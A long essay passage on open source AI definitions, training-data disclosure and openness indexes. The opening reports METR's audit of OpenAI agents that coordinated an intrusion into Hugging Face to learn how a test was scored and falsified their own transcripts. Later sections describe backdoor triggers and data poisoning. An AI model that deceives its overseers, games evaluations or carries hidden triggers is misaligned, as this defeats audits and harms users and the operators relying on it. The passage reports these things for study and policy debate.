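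METR checked whether its evidence was complete. OpenAI had first given it about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and later added 1,196 from a search for agents that had used the board. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents outside the set, about ten of the 100 should have had no match. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good test, but OpenAI supplied both of the records that METR compared. At least one point could be checked against an outside record. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

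The transcripts' authenticity was harder to check because the agents had tampered with them. Some agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript recorded another, and METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts. All were obvious, small-scale tests of the technique. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents in the attack, using about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. They warned that relying on the model in this way could weaken the investigation, Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. METR found that the model often adopted the agents' point of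 view. In one case it summarised an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* would let AI systems produce evidence but require a named human to give the opinion. METR's researchers put their names to the conclusions, but they could check only part of the analysis behind them.

METR took no payment apart from the free credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it, but readers have to take this statement on trust. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in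 future had affected its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

The audit established that the agents had coordinated the attack, and their reasoning indicated that they wanted to learn how the test was scored more than they wanted to steal answers. But METR could not say whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Under the agreement, the audit also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions the collaboration with METR and Redwood Research, but METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

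Open weights would have solved only some of these problems. Outsiders could have tested whether the main model behaved the same way again. But they would still have needed the transcripts to find out what the agents did that week, and a release of weights doesn't include transcripts.

### Three claims to check

Three claims will serve as test cases for what each kind of openness lets outsiders check.

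- Claim A: the developer did not train the model on private medical records. The evidence that would settle it is the complete training data from every stage, with proof that the developer used nothing else.
- Claim B: the model has no hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. One working trigger would refute it, and only an analysis of the weights that covers every possible input would prove it.
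- Claim C: a service runs the model that its developer published. Proof from the service's own machines that the published weights produced its answers would settle it.

All three claims are less precise than Zhao would accept. Before checking them, an auditor would have to define which records count as private, which behaviour counts as hidden, and which dates and customers the claim about the service covers. Each claim also needs different evidence, so a developer could make one easy to check and give outsiders no way to check the other two.

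## Definitions of open source AI and the dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. The definition lets a developer call a model open source while keeping some of its training data private, and most of the argument about it concerns this permission. Critics say a model with secret training data is no more open source than a program with secret source code. The OSI replies that without the permission there could be no open source AI in fields such as medicine, where developers often can't lawfully publish their data.

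### What the OSAID requires

The Open Source Initiative defines an open source AI system as one that people may use for any purpose without asking permission, and may study, modify and share. They must be able to study "how the system works and inspect its components". Inspecting components is a matter of inspectability, while studying how the system works sounds more like intelligibility. However, no developer of a large language model could promise intelligibility, and the rest of the definition requires only materials that people can examine.

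To exercise these freedoms, people need the "preferred form to make modifications". The phrase comes from the OSI's definition for software, where it means the source code. For a machine-learning system, the OSAID divides the preferred form into parameters, code and data information.

The parameters are the weights and any other settings the model learned. The developer must release them under OSI-approved terms. The OSAID uses "terms" for parameters and "licenses" for code because it was unclear in 2024 whether anyone could hold copyright in weights. The text suggests that a developer might also include checkpoints, but does not clearly require them.

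The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires the code to include everything the developer used to train and run the system, down to the scripts that filtered the data and the settings for the training run. This is stricter than its standard for software, which lets a program count as open source even if its developers used a proprietary compiler. The OSI explains that compilers follow common standards but training code doesn't, so people who lack the original training code can't simply use another version.

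Data information is a description of all the training data, including any that the developer can't share. It must state where the data came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered them. The developer must also list all publicly available data and all data that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and state where to find them.

The OSAID requires the same code and information about training data for weights as for a whole system, so a developer can't meet it by releasing only the weights and calling them "open source weights". Most open-weight models don't meet the definition because their developers withhold the training code. A model also fails if its licence forbids certain uses, however much its developer has published.

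### The skilled person

The data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The OSI takes the term "skilled person" from law, where it means anyone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for a particular task. Patent law similarly requires inventors to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. The test concerns knowledge, not money, so a developer can pass it even if rebuilding the model would take a data centre.

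The OSI does not specify what makes two systems substantially equivalent. Suppose a developer trains a model on 5 trillion tokens, and a second laboratory follows the description and gets a model that scores 80 on a set of tests where the original scored 81. Most people would probably call the two equivalent. But suppose the original data also included a thousand pages that taught the model to write insecure code after a certain phrase. At a thousand tokens each, those pages would make up one token in every 5 million. The developer might not know about them, and a description accurate in every other respect could leave them out. The second model would then do about as well on the tests but lack the fault, so the two would differ on claim B, that the model has no hidden behaviour.

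The test's wording, that a skilled person could build an equivalent system, is also hard to take literally when some of the data are private. Someone who reads that a model was trained on 40,000 scans from one hospital can't build an equivalent without scans. The OSI answers that another hospital could use the description to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. That helps hospitals, but not a skilled person who has no patients.

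### Four classes of training data

The OSI sorts training data into four classes by the legal limits on sharing it. A developer can train a model on data from all four and still call the model open source.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must publish | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, keep, change and pass on | The data | The data |
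| Public | Data that anyone may inspect while they remain available | Full details of where to find them, and a description in case they disappear | The data, until the links break |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, sometimes for a fee | Full details of where to get them | The data, for those who can pay |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer can't share for reasons it can explain, such as personal information | A detailed description of what they are, how the developer collected them and what they are like | Only the description |

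The table follows the OSI's FAQ, which is stricter than the definition itself. According to the FAQ, the developer must share open data, and the preferred form includes "all legally shareable data". The definition requires only a description of all the data and lists of the data that people can get elsewhere. A company's lawyers will read the definition first, and on a literal reading, the company could describe a dataset that it owns outright and is free to publish, without releasing it. The OSI evidently doesn't intend this. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring the complete training data, or detailed information where the developer can't distribute them.

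The developer also decides which class its data belong to, and the OSI does not check. Claim A is that the developer did not train the model on private medical records. If it had, the OSAID would require it to mention them in the data information, but an outsider could not tell from reading that description whether they had been left out. The OSAID therefore requires developers to disclose their use of unshareable data but does not enable outsiders to audit what they disclose.

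### The OSI's trial of existing models

In 2024 the OSI tried out drafts of the definition on existing models. Volunteers took on 13 systems whose makers described them as open, and did most of the work in May, as the Open Source Initiative recounts in its history of the process. It published these results:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
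| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

The OSI explains the four failures jointly, saying that the models lacked required components, had legal terms incompatible with open source principles, or both. It also warns that the results are "not certifications of any kind", a warning that is well founded. The volunteers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, months before the final text, and most could not finish because they could not find the documents they needed. LLM360 reviewed its own models, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for EleutherAI, which made the model. Three of the 13 systems, Arctic, OpenCV and Viking, are missing from the results.

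Because of these difficulties, the OSI concluded that it should continue to approve licences, as it does for software, and not certify individual models. Olmicro appears to meet the definition easily because its weights, code and data are all public, but no official body will confirm that it does.

The trial also tested whether the definition could leave out training data. Earlier that year, four working groups had each studied one system and voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. In the results, code, architecture and weights were "required", data-processing code was "likely required", and training datasets were only "maybe required", the same rating as research papers. The OSI set the cutoff for required components just above datasets. It admits that this choice was arbitrary and describes it as a hypothesis to test. The test was whether, without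 a data requirement, Pythia would still qualify, even though its dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and Llama, Grok and Phi would still fail.

Testing a definition on cases that people already agree about is reasonable, but the OSI's board had also insisted on examples of real systems that qualified. It had set a deadline of October 2024, partly because the people it consulted feared that European regulators would otherwise write their own definition. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, Kühn (2024) blames the missing data requirement on the board's wish for models that already qualified. Kühn argues that with so few systems available in 2024, the OSI was bound to treat whatever the first developers had done as legitimate. In *The Missing Third Leg*, Sam, who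 transcribed all 18 of the OSI's online town halls, also blames the design of the process for the exclusion of the data.

Wanting existing examples of open source AI was a weak reason to omit training data from the definition in 2024, and it is weaker now. The OSI itself praised Ai2 in 2025 for training models entirely on open datasets, and Ai2 has since published the training data for Olmicro.

### The argument for requiring the data

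The critics' argument has three premises:

1. People can study a system only if they have its source.
2. A model's training data are part of its source.
3. A description of the data cannot replace them.

If all three are true, a model whose developer withholds training data does not give people the freedom to study it and is not open source.

The OSI accepts most of the first premise. It makes access to the preferred form a precondition of all four freedoms, and it agrees that training data are important for studying a model. But it points out that its definition for software never guaranteed complete transparency. For example, that definition doesn't oblige programmers to ensure that others can compile the source code into an identical binary, though it does give others what they need to try. The OSI sees data information the same way, as enabling reproduction without requiring it. The comparison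 works for data that others can obtain, but it fails for unshareable data because outsiders don't have what they would need to attempt reproduction.

The second premise causes the most disagreement. Schneier states flatly in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that for a neural network, "the training data is the source code". The OSI denies this, and its most practical reason is that people can modify a trained model by training its weights further, without the original data.

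Other modifications do need the training data. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Mo Zhou, a developer at Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, described a test of the OSI's position. Zhou planned to put a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, into a small neural network using only a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. Zhou would then invite people who regard the weights as the preferred form for modification to repair the network by changing them. They could train it further on good examples, but without knowing the trigger they would find it hard to tell whether the repair had worked. Somebody with the training data could look for the examples that caused the behaviour, delete them and train again, so a programmer would surely prefer to have the data for this repair.

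The other reply is that withholding training data gives the original developers an advantage over everyone else. The OSI says that open source should give everyone the same ability to build on a system as its original developers. But for many models, according to *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a post on the OSI's forum, most of the work is collecting and curating a dataset that outsiders can't see. Outsiders can adapt the finished model, but only the company can improve the dataset and train a successor on it from scratch.

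So the second premise is true of some changes to a model and false of others. The OSI's position is less clear than its denial suggests, because the OSI also counts all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form. It is hard to see why data of the same kind would stop being part of that form when a law forbids sharing them, since the law does not change what a programmer would need to modify the model.

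The critics could also argue for open training data without comparing it to source code. In slides for the Free Software Foundation, the organisation behind the GNU Project, Kooyman states that the parts of a machine-learning application that are not software have no equivalent of source code. He nevertheless concludes that training data should be free, because users should have everything they need to control their own computing, including the means to retrain a model from scratch. This argument seems better than Schneier's because it depends on what people can do with the data rather than on what the data resemble.

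### Whether a description can replace the data

The OSI disputes the third premise, arguing that a description of the data is still useful. Readers can learn from it which groups of patients a dataset covers and allow for the dataset's biases. A hospital can use it to build a matching dataset, and a developer can drop the unshareable data and retrain on the rest.

A description of training data contains only what its author noticed and chose to mention. The makers of the image classifiers that confused snowy landscapes with wolves could have honestly described their data as photographs of wolves, given the number and source, and never mentioned snow. This weakness also affects some benefits that the OSI claims for its own definition, the OSAID. The OSI's 2025 report lists two checks that the OSAID lets developers who build on a model carry out, one for copyright problems and one for data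 poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. Developers can run these checks on data they can obtain, but no one can find poisoned examples by searching a description.

Defenders of the OSAID sometimes compare private data to a proprietary system library, ready-made code that comes with an operating system and that open source programs may rely on. A forum post called *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* rejects the comparison, arguing that people can verify how Emacs, an open source text editor, behaves even when it runs on Apple's proprietary macOS, whereas a model's output depends on its training data. This distinction is a little too sharp, since a faulty library can also change what a program does. But developers can usually switch to another library and keep their program, while switching to other training data would give them a different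 model.

Kühn objects that the OSAID does not let the public reproduce the scientific process developers use to build these systems. The third premise does not require that much. Even with all the data, a repeated training run may not produce the same weights, and very few people could afford to retrain a large model. But people who have the data, and not just a description of them, can search them, count what is in them and remove parts of them without retraining anything.

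### Data that developers cannot lawfully publish

The OSI's most persuasive arguments are legal. Patients may agree to let researchers train a diagnostic model on their records without agreeing to let strangers read them. Communities may also protect indigenous knowledge under rules that do not fit modern licences. If developers of open source AI had to publish all their training data, the OSI argues, open source AI would be confined to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while proprietary developers could use the rest.

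Copyright also makes training data difficult to share, because permission to train on a work does not always include permission to republish it. EU law, for example, allows developers to train on copyrighted material in some circumstances but does not let them redistribute it. The rules also vary by country, so data that can be shared freely in one may be restricted in another. The OSI gives the example of Michelangelo's *David*, over which the Italian state claims rights. A very large dataset is also almost certain to contain some copyrighted text by accident, and the OSI doesn't think a model should lose its open source status whenever someone finds such text in its training data.

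This shows that publishing the data is sometimes unlawful, but not that people can study a model properly without the data, so it does not contradict the three premises. The FSF draws the same distinction. In a statement quoted by FOSS Force (2025), it says there may be valid moral reasons for withholding personal medical data, but it would still describe an application built on such data as nonfree. It says using the application could be "ethically excusable" if it does a specialised job that is vital for society, such as diagnosing disease. The FSF would also want the software in the application to be free, and users to receive the application in a form that reasonably supports further training, retraining from scratch, or both.

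On this view, a hospital can ethically publish a valuable model without calling it free. The OSI would reply that the label matters, because laws and funders may favour open source AI, and the EU's AI Act makes exceptions for it. The hospital could lose these benefits by giving up the label. But the OSAID's exception for unshareable data is not limited to hospitals or to cases where people's health is at stake. A large company that trains a general chatbot on books and web pages can also classify much of its data as unshareable, and its data information will give readers no more access to that data than the hospital's would. A narrower exception for personal data would address the medical argument. Extending it to copyrighted material needs a separate defence, for which the OSI relies mostly on the claim that open source developers could not otherwise compete.

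Kühn adds that the people whose work fills the training sets had little say. The OSI consulted programmers, lawyers and policy specialists, but Kühn asks where the novelists, painters and musicians were. The OSI answers in its history of the process that nearly all its volunteers were affected by AI in some way. That is true of almost everybody, so it doesn't show that artists were among the volunteers.

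### Stricter definitions

The strictest rule now in use is the Digital Public Goods Standard, set by the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a registry of open projects that serve development. Since May 2025 the alliance has accepted AI systems only if their developers publish, under open licences, all the data used to train, validate and test them, according to *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025). Developers must also release the code and weights, document the model and its data, and report how they tested for bias and other risks. Mirón Torres, the chief technology officer of the alliance's secretariat, concedes that this is "a high bar" and may limit how many systems qualify.

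The Digital Public Goods Alliance went further than its own advisers. According to its paper *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, a group of experts had recommended keeping a yes-or-no test and making as much data available as possible, rather than all of it. The alliance also endorsed the OSAID in 2024. This is consistent with its stricter standard because the OSI accepts that others may set extra requirements and names the alliance's standard as an example. The alliance therefore thinks a model can be open source AI and still not be open enough for the public good.

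Pressure to change the standard continues. United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends judging openness by the Model Openness Framework, a graded scheme, and creating a "public-interest data stewardship pathway". The name suggests that a trusted body would manage the data rather than simply publish it, which might allow some of the medical models that the present rule excludes to qualify.

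The Free Software Foundation (FSF) has principles for free machine-learning applications but no finished definition. In its newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), the FSF announced a working group and a preliminary statement that a machine-learning application is free only if both its software and its training data are free. In May 2026, the *Machine Learning Team* page of the FSF's Free Software Directory still described the criteria as work in progress, and the directory judged only the software in such applications.

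In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation (FSF) asked Anthropic to share its complete training inputs and its model with users, as Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* reports. Anthropic's training data included a book whose copyright the FSF holds, and the FSF had received notice of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers. The book's licence lets anyone copy it, so copyright would not stop Anthropic from publishing that part of the data. Most of the other books in the case had no such licence, a difficulty the FSF's request doesn't address. In April the FSF rejected "responsible AI" licences, which forbid certain harmful uses. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes its objection that they don't require "complete training inputs" or the other things users need to control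 their computing.

The Software Freedom Conservancy is less certain which AI systems should count as open source. Kühn's ideal is a model trained only on public data under free software licences, but Kühn admits not knowing whether that is the only way to respect users' rights, and expects the best minds to need at least a decade to find out. Kühn objects above all to the word "definition". Kühn wanted the OSI to withdraw the OSAID and reissue it as recommendations, and planned to run for the OSI's board on that single issue. Kühn warned that once companies rely on version 1.0, the OSI will find it almost impossible to tell them that their models are no longer open source.

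By 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy had turned to the more immediate problem that many free software developers now write code with AI. It decided that bans alone were no longer a good strategy. Its *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations*, published in June 2026, offers people who use proprietary systems practical advice on limiting the damage from them, but leaves open when a model counts as free.

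Debian has come closest to a binding decision on individual models, because it has to decide which files to include in its operating system. Its main archive accepts only what meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, on which the OSI largely based its original definition of open source. For years Zhou has used "ToxicCandy" for a model that has an open source licence but hidden training data. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), a discussion of the draft OSAID, another participant supported Zhou and called the OSI's approach a "substantial weakening" of Debian's guidelines.

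In April 2025 Zhou put the question to the whole project. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) sets out Zhou's Proposal A, under which a model does not meet the guidelines if its developer withholds the original training data or the training program. Eight other members seconded it. An appendix notes that such a model might still comply with the OSAID. Another acknowledges that almost no useful existing model could enter the main archive. Debian's text plays this down on the ground that people routinely download models from elsewhere. Because they do, a strict rule would do little to change which models people run and would mainly affect what Debian vouches for.

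Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, before any vote. Members had not had enough time to prepare alternatives, and nobody knew how many existing packages the rule would affect. Zhou still considered the danger serious, because other systems build on Debian and would inherit a compromised model from it.

In August 2026, Debian voted on whether contributors may use language models in their work for the project (*General Resolution*, 2026). The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits this, and holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit. Members preferred it to "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. Debian has still not voted on whether a model without its training data is free.

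### The OSI's position since 2024

The OSI has kept to its definition. At a conference in Amsterdam in 2025, its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, described open source as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't, and rejected the idea that openness is a spectrum. He pointed out that Linux and BSD have different kinds of licence but both count as open source. In its report on the conference, the OSI found some progress, including more published training code from the makers of the Granite and DeepSeek R1 models and more open datasets, but complained that many people still say "open source AI" when they mean open weights. The OSI has little power to stop them because, as Kühn points out, it never secured a trademark on "open source".

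On 21 October 2026 the OSI held its first Open Source AI Salon in Raleigh, North Carolina. The invitation, Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salon*, described a day of discussion on the effects of the OSAID and how to apply it, with people from universities, industry, government and civil society. It asked guests not to share the link, to keep the group small and expert. This may have improved the discussion, but it is unlikely to satisfy those who thought the original process unfair. Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), posted on 10 November, presents the meeting as the first in a series on the future of the definition, and the OSI is inviting others to host more. Around the same time, Gabriel Toscano, the OSI's open source AI fellow, gave a talk on the state of the field at the All Things Open conference, which Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) announced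 on 1 December. The OSI's website still gives version 1.0 as the definition, with its rule on training data unchanged.

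## How openness is scored, and what the scores show

The Open Source Initiative treats open source as a threshold, but other groups think it more useful to ask how open a model is. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run an index of AI models at Radboud University in the Netherlands, compare openness to press freedom, which has legal, political and social sides and can't be measured with a single instrument the way temperature can. Scoring openness means deciding what to count and how much weight to give each item. Four groups have made these decisions differently, and a company can rank first on one list and below the middle of another.

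### What the four schemes count

People use "open" both for how many parts a developer has released and for the licences on those parts. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) call the first "completeness" and the second "openness". Their framework has 17 components and three classes. The lowest class, Open Model, requires the architecture, final weights and basic documents, including a description of the training data. Open Tooling adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Open Science, the highest class, adds the training data, data-processing code and intermediate checkpoints. A developer can't make up for a missing component by releasing others.

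The licence can decide whether a model counts as open. White and colleagues class BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research collaboration, as "source-available" because its licence is restrictive, while GPT-J, which uses the standard Apache 2.0 licence, counts as open.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse add up grades instead. They launched their index in July 2023 as Opening Up ChatGPT, and it is now the European Open Source AI Index. For each criterion, they grade a system as open, partial or closed and link to the evidence. The 2023 version gave one point for open and half a point for partial, and ranked systems by their totals. The European Open Source AI Index's *Main database of generative AI systems* lists 14 criteria. Five concern the release of data, weights and training code, and six concern documentation, from code comments to a peer-reviewed paper. The other three are a packaged version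 of the software, an interface for other programs, and the licences. By April 2026 the index no longer showed the package and the interface, leaving 12 criteria. Removing them was sensible, since a company can sell access to a completely closed model through an interface, but half of the remaining criteria now concern documentation.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a company's flagship model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. A company can satisfy most of them by stating a fact, such as the cost of training or the number of users. Publishing the model's weights earns one point and publishing the training code earns another, so a company that kept both secret could in principle score 98.

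Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched its Openness Index on 1 December 2025 and publishes the method. It grades six things from 0 to 3 and converts the total to a scale of 100:

score = 100 × (*W* + *L* + *D* + *K* + *M* + *C*) / 18

Here *W* is access to the weights and *L* is their licence, *D* is access to the training data and *K* is its licence, *M* is disclosure of the methods, and *C* is the training code and the terms on it. *D* and *K* are each averaged over pretraining and later training. A closed model can still get 2 of the 3 points for access if customers can see every token it produces, and 1 if they can see only some. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nano share the lowest score on Artificial Analysis's list, which is 6, or one point out of 18.

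| Scheme | Result | Licences | Released parts | Disclosed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework | One of three classes, or none | A condition for every part | The main measure | Only through required documents |
| European Open Source AI Index | A grade on each of 12 criteria, and a ranking | 1 criterion | 5 criteria | 6 criteria, all on documents |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 0 to 100 for a company | Hardly at all | A few indicators | Most indicators |
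| Artificial Analysis Openness Index | 0 to 100 for a model | 6 of 18 points, for weights and data | 9 of 18 points, for weights, data and code | 3 of 18 points, for methods |

There is no neutral way to set these proportions. In *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, a guide on the European index's website, Kalra (2025) explains that researchers who want to repeat an experiment care most about code, data and weights, while musicians care about attribution and where the training material came from. The grades on individual criteria are therefore more useful than the total, because readers can ignore the criteria that don't matter to them.

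### The 2025 Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in spring 2025 and asked them to report on their own practices. Seven did. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six others that they considered too significant to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 cases. The companies could then contest their scores.

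The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest result since the index began in 2023, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the resources behind their models, averaging 9.2 out of 34 points. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero in this area, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three. The only such information that a large majority disclosed was who supplied their computing power. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model, so readers can't tell how much of a good test result comes from the model having seen the questions before.

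Five of the 13 had published the weights of their flagship models. They averaged about 50, against about 35 for the eight that had not, but much of this gap is due to IBM. Without it the other four open-weight developers average about 39. The five fall into two groups:

| Open-weight developers | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM and AI21 Labs | 81 |
| DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | 30 |

The three developers in the lower group make some of the most widely used open-weight models, but on average they disclosed less than the closed developers did. Writer, which offers its model only as a service, ranked in the top three overall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's website, concludes that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. The index covers only five open-weight developers, so the evidence for even a correlation is weak. It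 also excludes non-profit organisations, so it doesn't show how a fully open developer such as Ai2 would score.

A company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into disclosure. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified or added information on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, more than a quarter of its final 66. Information that a company publishes only when a researcher asks for it is still public afterwards, so these gains are not necessarily a fault in the index. But they make companies that sent no report hard to compare with those that did.

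A zero can also mean that nobody found the disclosure. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources as the human team. The agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed information that the team had found on eight. People had to check the agent's findings because some only looked relevant. The final reports combined both searches, but the 2023 edition relied on human searchers, who may have missed a good deal.

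### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret

The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Three things changed at once between 2024 and 2025, so the drop doesn't by itself show that transparency collapsed.

The indicators changed most, and only nine of the 100 are the same as in 2024. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging old ones, often to make them stricter. Under the old rules, a company earned a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even in terms as uninformative as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities that it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

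The companies in the index changed too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, so the newcomers account for much of the drop. The way information was collected also changed. Every company submitted its own report in 2024, but not all companies did so in 2025. Mistral did not, and its score fell by 37 points, some of which may reflect the missing report.

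There is still some evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to take part, which doesn't depend on the indicators, fell from 74 to 30 per cent. It is safer to conclude that companies became less willing to be scored than that transparency fell by 17 points.

As of early December 2026, the December 2025 edition was the latest on the index's website. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports a decline in transparency, but that decline is the one from 2025.

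### Two models under two schemes

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model from August 2025, and Olmo 3 is a fully open family that Ai2 released before Olmicro. The table scores both under the Artificial Analysis index and the European index. Artificial Analysis uses both as examples in its published rubric, which lists all of Olmo 3's grades but only two of gpt-oss-120b's, for the model's licence and for access to its training data. Two more of gpt-oss-120b's grades follow from the rubric's wording, which gives full marks for downloadable weights and none for a data licence when the developer shares no substantial data. Its other two grades are estimates, with one point for methods because OpenAI published the architecture, and zero for code. The European scores are also estimates, made by applying the index's criteria to the evidence on its pages for the two models and counting a partial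 grade as half a point.

| | gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis | gpt-oss-120b, European index | Olmo 3, Artificial Analysis | Olmo 3, European index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Licence on the model | 3 of 3 | 0.5 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Training data | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Licence on the data | 0 of 3 | not separate | 1 of 3 | not separate |
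| Training code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Methods and documents | 1 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 5.5 of 6 |
| Total | 7 of 18 (39%) | 4.5 of 12 (38%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 11.5 of 12 (96%) |

The totals are close partly by chance. Under the Artificial Analysis rubric, gpt-oss-120b gets six of its seven points for the weights and their licence. Under the European criteria, it gets nearly half of its points for documents, mainly a detailed model card. The two schemes also score its licence differently. Artificial Analysis grades the licence on the weights and gives full marks for Apache 2.0. The European criterion covers the whole project, and the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* notes that the licence applies to the "model weights only". The same page cites one download as evidence for both the base model's weights and the finished model's, although it names no base model.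 Counting that download only once would cut the European total to 3.5 of 12, or 29 per cent.

Olmo 3 loses points for things that hardly affect an outsider who wants to examine it. Artificial Analysis deducts two points because anyone who reuses the training data has to credit the source. This could matter to a business, but it doesn't stop anyone from searching the data. European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* lists published data for every stage of training. Olmo 3 loses half a point there for peer review, since the index's note mentions one conference paper and includes a question about whether more are coming. On a strict reading, it should lose another half point, because the index requires an OSI-approved licence on the data as well as the model, and the note mentions only the model's licence.

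A scheme with thresholds would separate the two models more sharply. The European index lists no datasheet for gpt-oss-120b. If OpenAI has published no description of the training data, the model does not reach even the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework, although it scores 39 per cent on the European index.

Some disagreements are larger. The European Open Source AI Index listed 123 systems in August 2026, apparently in order of openness. IBM's Granite was 71st, five places below DeepSeek's R1, although IBM had scored 95 on the Transparency Index and DeepSeek 32. Neighbours on the list may be tied, and the Granite on it is a newer version, but these details can't explain such a large difference. IBM earned all 34 of the Transparency Index's points for training resources, some of which are for disclosing facts the European index doesn't cover, such as water use and the organisation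 chart. Another of the 34 is for giving a third party direct access to the training data. A company can earn it through a delegated audit, by admitting a single auditor. The European index gives an open grade only if all the data sources are shared or open for inspection, which lets the public audit them.

BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, ranked third on the European index. BLOOM's licence excludes it from the Model Openness Framework's open category, but the same licence lowers BLOOMZ's score on at most one of the European index's twelve criteria.

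### Measuring open-washing

Open-washing means calling a model open while withholding what people expect an open model to include. Measuring it requires comparing what a developer claims with what it releases. The European index is well suited to this because it includes only systems whose developers describe them as open, so a low score indicates a gap between the claim and the release.

The lowest entry in the European Open Source AI Index is Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton. Proton called it open source, but when the index added it in August 2025, its reviewers wrote that "Nothing about it is currently open." Lumo was still last a year later. Mistral is a less clear case. When the company released the weights of its Mistral 3 models in December 2025 without the training data, Liesenfeld (2025) accused it of open-washing for treating "open-weight" and "open-source" as the same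 thing. The criticism is fair by the OSAID, but people who download Mistral Large 3 can run and examine the model, which Lumo's users could not do. Grades on individual criteria show this difference, which a single label for both cases hides.

Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral zero for disclosing how it acquires data, and quotes the company's statement that "We do not communicate on our training datasets". A company that said nothing would also have got zero. The Transparency Index generally awards the point if a company explains that a contract forbids disclosure or names another party that holds the information, but Mistral's statement does neither. Its frankness does still prevent users from being misled.

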